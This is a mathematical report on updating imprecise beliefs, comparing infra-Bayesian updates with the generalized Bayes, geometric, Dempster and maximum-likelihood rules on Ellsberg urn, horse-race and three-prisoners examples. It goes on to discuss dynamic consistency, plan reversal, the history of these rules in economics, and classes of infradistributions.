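h(f|E) = min( f(R), f(R)/3 + (2/3)·f(B) ).

The first term comes from the urn with no black balls and the second from the urn with no yellow ones. The lower probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. The probability of red was exactly 1/3 before the report and can now be anything from 1/3 to 1.

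For events, there is often a shortcut. *Some Bounds for Conditional Lower Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2007) discusses a known lower bound on the conditional lower probability of A given E. The bound is the lower probability of A ∩ E divided by the sum of that number and the upper probability of the rest of E. It is exact if the lower probability is 2-monotone, as it is for the urn. For red, the bound is (1/3)/(1/3 + 2/3) = 1/3.

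### The infra-Bayesian update

After the observation, we only need to value gambles on red and black, but h is defined on gambles that also have a payoff for yellow. Kosoy and Appel use a function g to supply the payoffs on the outcomes that the observation ruled out. They extend a gamble f on E to 1_E·f + 1_E^c·g and apply h to the result.

These values need rescaling. A payoff of 0 throughout E has the value h(1_E^c·g), and a payoff of 1 throughout E has the value h(1_E + 1_E^c·g). Subtracting the lower value and dividing by the difference sends these to 0 and 1:

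(h|E,g)(f) = [ h(1_E·f + 1_E^c·g) − h(1_E^c·g) ] / [ h(1_E + 1_E^c·g) − h(1_E^c·g) ].

We write P_g(E) for the denominator. Kosoy and Appel call it the probability of E relative to g, though they also describe it as a measure of how much is at stake within E. When g = 0, it is the lower probability of E.

If h is the expectation under a single distribution μ, the terms containing g cancel, leaving μ(1_E·f)/μ(E), so ordinary conditioning doesn't depend on g. Under a minimum of several expectations, the update can depend on g because the payoff on yellow can change which composition is worst. Kosoy and Appel keep this dependence because an agent that planned for both branches may still care about the one that didn't happen, though whether its later choices follow the plan is a separate question.

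The update acts on each a-measure (m, b) separately. It restricts m to E, and the expected payoff earned outside E, which no longer depends on f, becomes part of the constant term. The update then subtracts h(1_E^c·g) from every constant term, which is the most it can subtract without making any of them negative, and divides both parts by P_g(E). The result is

( m restricted to E, b + m(1_E^c·g) − h(1_E^c·g) ) / P_g(E).

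Suppose yellow pays 1/2. After restriction, the urn with no black balls has mass 1/3, all on red, and yellow contributes (2/3)·(1/2) = 1/3 to the constant term. The urn with no yellow balls keeps 1/3 on red and 2/3 on black, with a constant term of 0. Here h(1_E^c·g) = 0, so there is nothing to subtract, and P_g(E) = 1/3 + (2/3)·(1/2) = 2/3. Dividing by 2/3 gives one a-measure that values f at f(R)/2 + 1/2 and another that values it at f(R)/2 + f(B). The posterior takes the smaller value:

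f(R)/2 + min(f(B), 1/2).

The a-measures started with mass 1 and constant term 0. They now have masses of 1/2 and 3/2, and one has a constant term of 1/2.

### The four posteriors

If yellow pays γ, with γ between 0 and 1, the same steps give

[ f(R) + 2·min(f(B), γ) ] / (1 + 2γ).

The table compares three choices of γ with Walley's rule, for payoffs in [0, 1].

| Update | Value of f | Bet on red | Bet on black | Sure payoff of 1/4 |
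|---|---|---|---|---|
| generalized Bayes | min(f(R), f(R)/3 + (2/3)·f(B)) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 |
| g = 0 | f(R) | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| g = 1/2 | f(R)/2 + min(f(B), 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| g = 1 | f(R)/3 + (2/3)·f(B) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 |

With g = 0, yellow is the worst possible outcome, so the worst composition has as many yellow balls as possible and no black ones, and red becomes certain. With g = 1, yellow is the best possible outcome, so the worst composition has no yellow balls. Kosoy and Appel consider g = 1 the better choice for an agent that doesn't care about the ruled-out branch, because its expectations then tend to come from the distributions that made the observation most likely, whereas with g = 0 they tend to come from those that made it least likely.

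The posterior for g = 1/2 agrees with a fair coin on events, but it assigns the value 3/8 to a sure payoff of 1/4. While the sure payoff is below 1/2, black pays less than yellow, so the adversary chooses the urn without yellow balls and every increase in the payoff counts in full. Above 1/2, the adversary switches to the urn without black balls, and further increases count only on red, which has probability 1/3. Going from 0 to 1/4 raises the value by 1/4 before rescaling, out of a total range of 2/3, and (1/4)/(2/3) = 3/8. A coherent lower prevision must assign each constant payoff c the value c, so this posterior isn't one.

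The formulas for g = 0 and g = 1 in the table hold only for payoffs in [0, 1]. On the wider class of gambles in the December definition, the posterior for g = 0 is f(R) + 2·min(f(B), 0), which gives a sure loss of 1 the value −3. The posterior for g = 1 gives a sure payoff of 2 the value 4/3.

No choice of γ gives Walley's answer, because the values of bets on red and black add up to 1 for every γ from 0 to 1, whereas Walley's add up to 1/3. (Values of γ outside that range give the same posteriors on [0, 1] as the nearest end.) But Walley's rule does give a lower bound. Let h be crisp with h(1_E) > 0, and let f have payoffs in [0, 1] and conditional value c under Walley's rule. Every member of the credal set then satisfies μ(1_E·f) ≥ c·μ(E). By this inequality and concavity,

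h(1_E·f + 1_E^c·g) ≥ h(c·1_E + 1_E^c·g) ≥ c·h(1_E + 1_E^c·g) + (1 − c)·h(1_E^c·g).

Subtracting h(1_E^c·g) and dividing by P_g(E) shows that the infra-Bayesian value is at least c, whatever g is.

Adding the constant c to the lapsing deal lets us write Walley's rule as h(1_E·f + c·1_E^c) = c. The payoff outside E is now c, a refund of the price, which depends on the gamble. The infra-Bayesian update instead uses the same payoff g outside E for every gamble.

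### Geometric and Dempster conditioning

For an event A, setting g = 0 gives h(1_{A∩E})/h(1_E), the lower probability of "A and E" divided by that of E. This is the geometric rule, which *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics* (2021) uses to sharpen the bounds from generalized Bayes. With g = 1, the combined gamble pays 1 on A ∪ E^c, and the update becomes

[ v(A ∪ E^c) − v(E^c) ] / [ 1 − v(E^c) ],

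where v is the lower probability. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) gives the same expression for Dempster's rule of conditioning. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) describes the geometric rule as a natural dual of Dempster's for belief functions. In the infra-Bayesian formula, going from one to the other means replacing the worst possible off-event payoff with the best.

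Dempster defined his rule for belief functions. The rule moves the weight on each set S to S ∩ E, drops the weight on sets that don't overlap E, and rescales the rest (Gong and Meng, 2017, *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*). In the urn, learning "not yellow" moves the weight of 2/3 on {black, yellow} to {black}, so the posterior is precise.

A horse race from Miranda's survey shows how much the rules' results can differ. The lower probabilities of winning are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.3 for horses a, b and c, and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 for the pairs {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. Horse c may be injured, so we condition on a or b winning. Miranda calculates the lower values for generalized Bayes, and the formulas above give the other values.

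| Rule | Probability of a | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|
| generalized Bayes | 0.20 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.80 |
| geometric (g = 0) | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| Dempster (g = 1) | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The geometric and Dempster answers both lie within Walley's range, but they don't overlap.

Gong and Meng also discuss the three prisoners puzzle. A, B and C await execution, and one of them, chosen at random, will get parole. A asks a guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully says B. If A gets parole, the guard could have named either B or C, and we don't know how he chooses. The case where C gets parole and the guard names B has probability 1/3, like red in the urn. The two cases where A gets parole, with the guard naming B or C, split another 1/3 in an unknown proportion, much as black and yellow split 2/3.

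A's chance of parole was 1/3 before the guard answered. After the answer, generalized Bayes gives a range from 0 to 1/2, the geometric rule gives 0, and Dempster's rule gives 1/2. The results for A would have been the same if the guard had named C. Under generalized Bayes, A's chance becomes less precise whatever the guard says, which Gong and Meng call dilation. Under Dempster's rule, a bet on A's parole is worth 1/3 before the answer and 1/2 after either answer, so anyone who sold it before and bought it back after would certainly lose 1/6.

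### Agreement with maximum likelihood

Maximum-likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler studied in 1993, keeps only the members of the credal set that gave the observation its highest probability, conditions each of them, and takes the lowest expectation. For the urn it keeps only the composition without yellow balls, so it agrees with Dempster's rule. To see when this holds in general, let h be crisp, let U be the upper probability of E, and let f have payoffs in [0, 1]. Since 1_E·f + 1_E^c = 1 − 1_E·(1 − f), the update with g = 1 equals

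1 − max over μ of μ(1_E·(1 − f)) / U.

Maximum-likelihood updating gives the same expression, except that the maximum covers only the members with μ(E) = U. The two rules agree on f exactly when one of those members attains the overall maximum.

On a finite space this always happens if the lower probability is 2-monotone and the credal set contains every distribution that satisfies its bounds. The gambles 1_E and 1_E·(1 − f) are comonotone, so a single ordering of the outcomes produces a distribution that maximises both expectations. Under the same conditions, choosing g = 0 amounts to keeping the members of the credal set that gave E its lowest probability.

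The agreement can fail when a credal set isn't determined by its lower probabilities. The earlier set with extreme points (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) is an example. Suppose we learn that state 3 is false. The second extreme point gives this observation its highest probability, 3/4, so maximum likelihood conditions that point and values a bet on state 2 at (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. The g = 1 update values the same bet at (1/2 − 1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. It also assigns 1/3 to a bet that pays half as much, whereas a coherent lower prevision would halve the value, so this posterior isn't coherent even on payoffs in [0, 1]. Dempster's formula for events therefore doesn't determine how the g = 1 update values other gambles.

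### Which properties survive an update

Updating an infradistribution gives another infradistribution whenever P_g(E) is positive. Replacing f by 1_E·f + 1_E^c·g preserves order and mixtures, so the result is still monotone and concave. The rescaling then normalises it. The Lipschitz constant can grow because the update divides by P_g(E). In the urn with g = 0, the constant rises from 1 to 3.

Updating generally doesn't preserve crispness or the property that h(c) = c for every constant c. It does preserve two weaker properties for particular choices of g, and its effect on a single a-measure shows why.

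- If every minimal point has b = 0 and we update with g = 0, nothing enters the constant terms, so they remain 0.
- If every minimal point has λ + b = 1 and we update with g = 1, each unit of mass lost outside E becomes a unit of constant term. The sum stays the same until the subtraction and rescaling, which turn 1 back into 1.

A crisp infradistribution has both properties before the update. Generalized Bayes, by contrast, always returns a coherent lower prevision because its result is a minimum of conditional expectations.

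Updating on E and then on F with the same g is equivalent to updating once on E ∩ F. In both cases the combined gamble equals f on E ∩ F and g everywhere else, and the shift and scale from the first update cancel in the second. If the two updates use different g's, the result is still equivalent to a single update on E ∩ F, whose off-event payoff is the first g outside E and the second g on the part of E outside F.

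The infra-Bayesian update also satisfies an exact product rule. Rearranging its definition gives

h(1_E·f + 1_E^c·g) = h(1_E^c·g) + P_g(E)·(h|E,g)(f).

With g = 0, this means that h(1_E·f) equals the lower probability of E times the updated value of f. For Walley's conditional values, Pelessoni and Vicig prove only that h(1_E·f) is at least the corresponding product when the conditional value is positive. For a bet on red in the urn, h(1_E·f) is 1/3, while the product using Walley's conditional value is (1/3)·(1/3) = 1/9.

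On infinite spaces, we can update directly only on events with continuous indicators. On the interval [0, 1], the only such events are the impossible event and the whole space. Kosoy and Appel therefore also allow updates on a continuous likelihood function L, which gives the probability of the observation at each outcome. They replace the combined gamble with L·f + (1 − L)·g. Updating on L is the same as an ordinary update on a larger space whose outcomes also specify whether the observation occurred.

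The same formula applies to unreliable reports. Suppose our informant always says "not yellow" for red and black balls, and also says it for a quarter of the yellow ones. With g = 0, a bet on red is worth (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, compared with 1 when the report is reliable. With g = 1, it is worth 1/3 in either case.

### Updating a prior over hypotheses

A Bayesian who is unsure between several hypotheses updates each one and reweights it by the probability it gave the observation. Kosoy and Appel prove the same theorem for infradistributions. Give hypothesis hᵢ the prior probability ζᵢ, and write Pᵢ for its value of P_g(E). Then

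(Σ ζᵢ·hᵢ | E,g) = Σ ζᵢ·Pᵢ·(hᵢ|E,g) / Σ ζᵢ·Pᵢ.

The proof is by substituting the mixture into the definition of the update. The numerator becomes the sum of ζᵢ·[hᵢ(1_E·f + 1_E^c·g) − hᵢ(1_E^c·g)], and each bracket equals Pᵢ·(hᵢ|E,g)(f). Setting f = 1 gives the denominator.

Suppose we flip a fair coin to choose between the original urn and one with exactly 30 balls of each colour. The probability of "not yellow" is 2/3 for the balanced urn whatever g is, but for the original urn P_g(E) depends on g.

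| Off-event payoff | P_g(E), original urn | P_g(E), balanced urn | New weight of original urn | Value of a bet on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| g = 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| g = 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/5 |

The same report counts against the original urn when g = 0, for it when g = 1, and neither for nor against it when g = 1/2. The weights therefore can't be read as ordinary probabilities that the hypotheses are true.

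No such theorem holds for generalized Bayes with a single set of weights. Applied to the whole mixture, it gives lower probabilities of 2/5 for red and 1/3 for black. Applied to each urn separately, it gives 1/3 for red and 0 for black in the original urn, and 1/2 for each color in the other. Averaging the urns' values to match the mixture requires a weight of 3/5 on the original urn for red, but 1/3 for black. The weights differ because the two bets have different worst-case compositions, and the report has a different probability under each.

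Kosoy and Appel extend the result to uncertain priors. If a joint model consists of beliefs about a first variable and an infrakernel for a second, its update has the same structure, except that the updated kernel may lack a uniform Lipschitz bound. Each hypothesis still has its own update, but the beliefs about which hypothesis is right change in a more complicated way. In the example with g = 0, suppose the chance of the original urn could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Before rescaling, a bet on red has the value 1/3 whatever that chance is. The lower probability of "not yellow" is 0.6·(1/3) + 0.4·(2/3) = 7/15, so the bet's updated value is (1/3)/(7/15) = 5/7.

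### When the denominator is zero

The infra-Bayesian update is undefined when P_g(E) = 0. In that case, the worst-case value is the same whether we receive 0 or 1 throughout E. By monotonicity, it is also the same for every payoff in between, so no choice about what happens within E can improve it.

For a crisp h, the update can fail only if E has lower probability 0, since superadditivity gives P_g(E) ≥ h(1_E). With g = 0, it fails whenever the lower probability is 0. With g = 1, the denominator is the upper probability of E, so the update fails only if every member of the credal set gives E probability 0. *Updating with Belief Functions, Ordinal Conditioning Functions and Possibility Measures* (2013) states the same condition for Dempster's rule, which requires the observed event to have positive plausibility, the term for upper probability in the theory of evidence.

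In Walley's theory, an event with lower probability 0 can still have conditional prices, but h no longer determines them. Miranda notes that the smallest coherent choice is the vacuous one, which values f at its lowest payoff on E. Gong and Meng discuss such a case, in which a boxer is about to fight a wrestler and someone tosses a fair coin. We know nothing about who will win or how the result relates to the coin. A witness then says that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.

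This report has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1, so the update with g = 0 is undefined. With g = 1, the boxer's chance of having won is exactly 1/2, a value carried over from the coin. The smallest update that is coherent in Walley's sense allows any chance from 0 to 1.

The vacuous answer can also discard information. Suppose an urn holds either 30 red, 30 black and 30 yellow balls or only red ones, we don't know which, and the ball drawn isn't red. Every distribution that allows this observation makes black and yellow equally likely. But because the balls might all have been red, the lower probability of "not red" is 0, and the smallest coherent choice gives a bet on black a value of 0. Regular extension, which Miranda mentions as a way to update coherently in some such cases, conditions only the distributions that give the observation positive probability, so it gives the bet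 a value of 1/2.

The infra-Bayesian update with g = 1 also gives 1/2. If red pays γ, with γ strictly between 0 and 1, the update is

min( 1, (f(B) + f(Y)) / (2γ) ).

The values become extreme as γ approaches 0. With γ = 1/10, for example, a sure payoff of 1/10 has value 1, the same as the best possible payoff.

If E has upper probability 0, as "b or c" does in the earlier example where a is certain, then P_g(E) = 0 for every g, so no infra-Bayesian update of h can recover the conditional prices that a set of desirable gambles records.

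In a mixture, a hypothesis with P_g(E) = 0 gets weight 0, and the others are updated as usual. Kosoy and Appel rely on this to keep an agent from concluding that nothing it does matters, since a broad enough prior should contain some hypothesis under which its choices still make a difference. With g = 0, however, a hypothesis can get weight 0 without being refuted. For example, a prior might give weight 1/2 to the urn that may be all red and 1/2 to an urn known to hold 30 balls of each colour. Drawing a ball that isn't red then removes the first hypothesis when g = 0, even though one of its two compositions is the same as the second urn's. With g = 1, both hypotheses have P_g(E) = 2/3 and keep equal weight.

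## When later choices follow the earlier plan

The infra-Bayesian update depends on g, the payoff on outcomes that the observation has ruled out. Kosoy and Appel accept this dependence to get dynamic consistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if it still prefers, after the observation, the plan it judged best in advance. With a single probability distribution, ordinary conditioning guarantees this. An agent that maximises the worst case over a credal set has no such guarantee, and Kovach (2021) remarks that there is no obvious way to update its preferences. Calculations and proofs without a named source are this report's own.

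### A reversal on the urn

Suppose someone will draw a ball from the 90-ball urn and tell us whether it is yellow. If it isn't, we may bet on red or on black, and we decide now which. If it is yellow, we receive a payment of either 0 or 1, and we know in advance which. If that payment is 1, planning to bet on black is the same as betting on "black or yellow".

| | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Value in advance if yellow pays 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
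| Value in advance if yellow pays 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After "not yellow", generalized Bayes | 1/3 | 0 |
| After "not yellow", update with g = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After "not yellow", update with g = 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If yellow pays 1, the best plan is to bet on black. But after hearing "not yellow", a maximiner who uses generalized Bayes values black at 0 and red at 1/3, and switches to red. If yellow pays 0, the best plan is to bet on red, and the same person keeps to it. A maximiner who uses Dempster's rule, which corresponds to g = 1, keeps to the plan when yellow pays 1 but switches from red to black when yellow pays 0.

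Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use a similar urn to show that the conflict doesn't depend on the details of either rule. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the remaining bets are the same whatever yellow would have paid, so an agent that considers only what can still happen must rank them the same way in both cases. The typical Ellsberg preferences are for red over black when yellow pays 0 and black over red when yellow pays 1. They are therefore incompatible with backward induction, which solves each later decision as if it were the whole problem.

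In the urn, the payment for yellow is fixed. Diffractor and Vanessa motivate their update with a problem in which the payoff on the other branch depends on the agent's own plan. The agent sees the result of a fair coin and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments:

- In COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

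Always saying "tails" has an expected payoff of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5. Naming the side that came up yields 1 in COPY but 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees only 0.25. The other two deterministic plans guarantee 0.25 and 0, so always saying "tails" is the best of the four.

Suppose the coin comes up heads. Both environments gave this result a probability of 1/2, so it is not evidence for either. Each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so an agent that conditions both environments is indifferent between the answers. The tie disappears if the agent also counts what it expected to earn on tails, which was 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is then worth min(0.5 + 0.5, 0 + 0.25) = 0.25, and saying "tails" is worth min(0 + 0.5, 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.5. These are the values the two plans had in advance. The expected earnings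 on tails are the constant terms of two a-measures, each with mass 1/2.

### Why the matching payoff works

Let g be what the plan pays outside E, and let f₁ and f₂ be two gambles on E. If P_g(E) is positive, the definition of the update gives

(h|E,g)(f₁) − (h|E,g)(f₂) = [ h(1_E·f₁ + 1_E^c·g) − h(1_E·f₂ + 1_E^c·g) ] / P_g(E).

The difference after the observation is the difference in advance divided by a positive number, so its sign can't change.

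This preserves the ranking of every pair of options on E. When P_g(E) = 0 and payoffs lie in [0, 1], every choice within E has the same value in advance, so there is no ranking to reverse. The proof requires only a number for each complete plan and doesn't use concavity or any other special property of infradistributions, so the idea also works for other kinds of preference.

### Earlier versions of the rule

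In August 2020, Kosoy and Appel listed the extra data that allow a dynamically consistent update as one of the innovations they had not found elsewhere. One of the theory's developers later acknowledged in an online comment that an equivalent update rule appears in a 1993 economics paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. A working paper with the same title dates from 1991.

*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires 2002) explains how Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule works. In Savage's expected utility theory, we can compare two options given an event E by assigning both the same payoffs outside E and asking which we would prefer in advance. Savage's sure-thing principle guarantees that our preference will be the same whatever those payoffs are. The preference of an agent that dislikes ambiguity does depend on them, so Gilboa and Schmeidler make the choice of payoffs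 part of the rule. For any given choice, the resulting preference is the same as the one in the proof above.

Gilboa and Schmeidler recommend attaching the best possible prize to the case where E does not happen. As Pires describes it, the agent behaves as if it would have received that prize had E not happened, and so treats E as a disappointment. This is the g = 1 update. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that it agrees with maximum-likelihood updating when both a capacity and a set of priors can represent the preferences.

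The 1993 paper's rule applies to preferences. According to the developer's comment, the paper has neither a-measures nor the matching description by nonlinear functionals. The recommended version of the rule is not dynamically consistent in general, because attaching the best prize reverses the urn plan when yellow pays 0. To guarantee consistency, the attached payoffs must come from the plan the agent actually made.

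The economists Mark Machina and David Schmeidler had already stated that requirement in 1992. Hanany and Klibanoff report that the pair adapted a rule Machina had proposed in 1989 for gambles with known probabilities. If g is the original plan and E happens, the agent compares f₁ and f₂ by extending both with g outside E. This gives exactly the infra-Bayesian ranking, so the 1992 rule is a closer precedent for the consistent update than the 1993 recommendation.

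Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, write the same rule numerically by applying the agent's original value function to the completed plan. This is the infra-Bayesian formula, apart from shifting and rescaling. They agree that the rule is dynamically consistent but object that it fails what they call closure, because the updated preferences may not belong to the class the agent started with. This happens in the urn example with a payment of 1/2 on yellow, where the agent starts with a credal set and ends with a functional that no credal set can produce.

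Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton proved that if preferences satisfy essentially all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle, this rule is closed only for agents whose beliefs behave like a single probability distribution. This excludes agents who make Ellsberg's choices.

Infradistributions are closed under the rule and still allow those choices because they violate another of Savage's axioms. Under that axiom, our preference between betting on two events can't depend on the size of the prize. When yellow pays 1/2, the posterior is f(R)/2 + min(f(B), 1/2). If the prize is 1, bets on red and black are both worth 1/2, but if the prize is 1/2, the bet on red is worth 1/4 and the bet on black is worth 1/2.

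Hanany and Klibanoff credit Eichberger and Grant with an earlier class of preferences, quadratic in probabilities, that allows aversion to ambiguity and is closed under the same rule. Kosoy and Appel add the representation by a-measures. The constant terms already include the payoff from the discarded branch, so the agent no longer needs to remember it.

### Keeping the posterior a set of probabilities

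Hanany and Klibanoff wanted the posterior to remain a set of ordinary probability distributions that a maximiner could use. They prove that no rule of this kind can always preserve the whole advance ranking. The urn is again a counterexample when yellow pays 1/2. In advance, a bet of 1 is worth 1/3 on either red or black, but a bet of 1/2 is worth 1/6 on red and 1/3 on black. Under any set of distributions on red and black, halving both bets halves both values, so bets that tie at 1 must also tie at 1/2.

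They therefore require only that the chosen plan remain optimal among the available options that have the same payoffs outside E. The ranking of rejected options may change. They argue that a reversal matters only when it affects a plan the agent meant to carry out.

Their most inclusive rule takes the distributions under which the chosen bet is at least as good as the alternatives, conditions them on the observation, and finds the bet's lowest conditional value. It then keeps every distribution in the original credal set under which the bet's conditional value is at least that high. If yellow pays 0, the agent planned to bet on red, and the rule keeps the compositions with at most 30 black balls, so the posterior probability of red is between 1/2 and 1. If yellow pays 1, the agent planned to bet on black, and the rule keeps the compositions with at least 30 black balls, so the posterior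 probability of black is between 1/2 and 2/3. The agent follows its plan in both cases.

A single posterior that makes red and black equally likely would also be consistent, because the agent would be indifferent between them. Hanany and Klibanoff rule out this solution by adding another option. On the 90-ball urn, this could be a sure payment of 0.6 after "not yellow". In advance, the option is worth 0.2 if yellow pays 0, compared with 1/3 for red, and 0.6 if yellow pays 1, compared with 2/3 for black. The agent would therefore reject it in both cases.

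To keep rejecting the added option after the observation, the agent must give red a probability of at least 0.6 if yellow pays 0, and black a probability of at least 0.6 if yellow pays 1. No single distribution does both. The added option also narrows the posterior sets, from [1/2, 1] to [0.6, 1] for red and from [1/2, 2/3] to [0.6, 2/3] for black, even though the agent never takes it.

Hanany and Klibanoff prove that an update rule must depend on the available options if its posterior must be a set of priors and every optimal plan must remain optimal after the update. The infra-Bayesian update depends on the planned payoff outside E but not on the available options. The drawback is that its posterior may no longer be a credal set.

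Epstein and Schneider instead keep generalized Bayes and restrict the initial credal set. The set must be rectangular, meaning that recombining its marginal and conditional probabilities adds no new members. Hanany and Klibanoff show that their most inclusive update rules agree with generalized Bayes on these sets.

The urn's credal set isn't rectangular for the question of whether the ball is yellow. The probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red given "not yellow". Making the set rectangular means allowing every combination of the two, so the probability of red can be anything from 1/9 to 1, although exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. It also lowers the value of a bet on "black or yellow" from 2/3 to 0. Generalized Bayes no longer reverses the plan, but only because betting on black is no longer the best plan when yellow pays 1.

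### Payoffs that can no longer occur

Suppose two people start with the same beliefs about the urn and both learn that the ball is not yellow. One holds a ticket, now worthless, that would have paid 1 on yellow. If each uses their own earlier payoff as g, the ticket holder bets on black and the other bets on red. They have the same evidence and face the same remaining outcomes, so their beliefs about the ball don't seem to justify different bets.

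Pires rules out this dependence by assuming that conditional preferences have the maximin form and ignore everything outside E, a condition called consequentialism. Her only link between these and the advance preferences is the refund form of generalized Bayes. If every prior gives E positive probability, these assumptions require the agent to condition every prior on E. Pires concedes that the rule can seem extreme, because it keeps priors that made the observation very unlikely, but she argues that a cautious agent should reject a prior only when sure that it is wrong.

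A defender of g can reply that the ticket was part of a hedge. Together with a bet on black, it covered all sixty balls of unknown colour, for an expected payoff of exactly 2/3. A policy of switching to red after "not yellow" guarantees only 1/3. Hanany and Klibanoff argue that a dynamically consistent rule is the one a person would want to adopt in advance. The reply is convincing if we judge the whole policy, but less so for someone who has already heard the report and asks what the old hedge can still contribute. Kosoy and Appel judge whole policies because their worst-case guarantees apply to policies.

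No reversal occurs if Walley's conditional prices are read as present commitments to deals that are called off if E does not happen. Treating a conditional price as the price the person will offer after learning E requires a further assumption.

Even with that assumption, generalized Bayes causes no reversal for someone who strictly prefers f₁ to f₂ only when h(f₁ − f₂) > 0. If both options pay g outside E, the payoffs from g cancel, and the advance comparison depends on h(1_E·(f₁ − f₂)). Let c be the generalized Bayes value of f₁ − f₂, so that h(1_E·(f₁ − f₂ − c)) = 0. When E has positive lower probability, h(1_E·(f₁ − f₂ − x)) strictly decreases as x increases, so h(1_E·(f₁ − f₂)) is positive exactly when c is positive. The strict preference is therefore the same before and after learning E, whatever g is.

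On the urn, exchanging a bet on black for a bet on red has a lower prevision of −1/3 both in advance and after learning "not yellow". The reverse exchange has a lower prevision of −1/3 in advance and −1 afterward. None of these values is positive, so this person is undecided at both stages. The plan reversal comes from combining generalized Bayes with the maximin rule. Someone who avoids it by using Walley's prices this way gives up complete preferences, and the theory doesn't determine which bet they should take.

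### When information widens uncertainty

In the three prisoners puzzle, generalized Bayes dilates A's chance of parole from exactly 1/3 to a range from 0 to 1/2, whichever prisoner the guard names. These intervals don't show how A's chances after the two answers are linked. If the guard always names B when he has a choice, A's chance is 1/2 after "B" and 0 after "C". If he always names C, the chances are reversed. Any habit that raises A's chance after one answer lowers it after the other, and averaging over the answers always gives 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that such intervals don't fully represent a person's beliefs and that this matters for dilation. The wider interval is therefore a reasonable description of someone who doesn't know the guard's habit, which now affects what his answer means, even though A seems certain to know less after listening. Dilation also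 occurs outside Walley's coherent models, and *Envelope Theorems and Dilation with Convex Conditional Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2005) studies it for a wider class.

The difficulty comes when a maximiner acts on each interval separately. Suppose A holds a ticket that pays 1 if A gets parole, and can sell it for 0.2 after the guard answers. Let s be the probability that A gets parole and the guard names B, which can be anything from 0 to 1/3. Keeping the ticket after "B" and selling it after "C" has an expected payoff of s + 0.2·(2/3 − s), which is lowest at s = 0. The other plans follow in the same way:

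| After "B" | After "C" | Worst-case value in advance |
|---|---|---|
| keep | keep | 1/3 |
| sell | sell | 1/5 |
| keep | sell | 2/15 |
| sell | keep | 2/15 |

The best plan is to keep the ticket whatever the guard says. After either answer, however, the ticket's worst-case value under generalized Bayes is 0, so a maximiner sells it for 0.2. The maximiner would therefore pay up to 1/3 − 1/5 = 2/15 not to hear the answer. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that dynamic consistency is needed to ensure that information never has negative value.

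The problem can still occur when preferences are incomplete. Someone who prefers an option only when it is better under every distribution strictly prefers always keeping the ticket to always selling it. But after hearing either answer, they are undecided and may sell. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it holds the payoff on the other branch fixed, and here the choices on both branches change. The person can avoid the loss by following the original plan whenever they are undecided.

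Under the infra-Bayesian update, A keeps the ticket if the off-event payoff g comes from the best plan. After "B", keeping completes a plan worth 1/3, while selling completes one worth 2/15. But if g comes from a plan to sell after "C", selling after "B" completes a plan worth 1/5 and keeping completes one worth 2/15, so A sells. The same thing happens in the coin problem. If an agent is already committed to saying "heads" after tails, saying "heads" after heads too guarantees 0.25 instead of 0, although always saying "tails" would have guaranteed 0.5. To find the best plan, the agent must compare complete plans, because an update with g fixed can improve only the choices on the remaining branch.

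## What the constant term and variable mass add

When a yellow ball paid 1/2, learning that the ball wasn't yellow turned the urn's credal set into a-measures with masses of 1/2 and 3/2, one of them with a constant term of 1/2. Kosoy and Appel wrote in December 2020 that updating in a dynamically consistent way requires going beyond crisp infradistributions. They were wrong to say that earlier work on imprecise probability didn't seem to have done so, since models with a constant term had been in print since 2003 and models with variable mass also appeared well before 2020. But none of the closest models contains the posterior described above. Proofs and numerical examples without a named source are again this report's own.

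### Sorting infradistributions by their minimal points

Kosoy and Appel define several classes of infradistribution and prove that a condition on the minimal points is equivalent to an equation for h. In the equations, c is any real number and a ≥ 0.

| Class | Minimal points | Equation | Example on the urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| crisp | λ = 1 and b = 0 | h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) | the original urn |
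| C-additive | λ = 1 | h(c + f) = c + h(f) | the functional q below |
| homogenous | b = 0 | h(af) = a·h(f) | the posterior for g = 0 |
| cohomogenous | λ + b = 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) | k, and the posterior for g = 1 |
| general | λ + b ≥ 1 | none | the posterior for g = 1/2 |

In the expression m(f) + b, doubling f doubles m(f) but leaves b unchanged, so values scale with f only if b = 0 at the minimal points. Adding c to f adds λc, which equals c only if λ = 1. C-additivity holds if h(c) = c for every constant c, because every member of H then satisfies λc + b ≥ c for arbitrarily large positive and negative c, which forces λ = 1.

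Normalisation requires λ + b ≥ 1 throughout H. A homogenous infradistribution therefore has masses of at least 1, and a cohomogenous one has masses of at most 1. Any two of the equations λ = 1, b = 0 and λ + b = 1 imply the third so, for example, an infradistribution that is both homogenous and C-additive is crisp.

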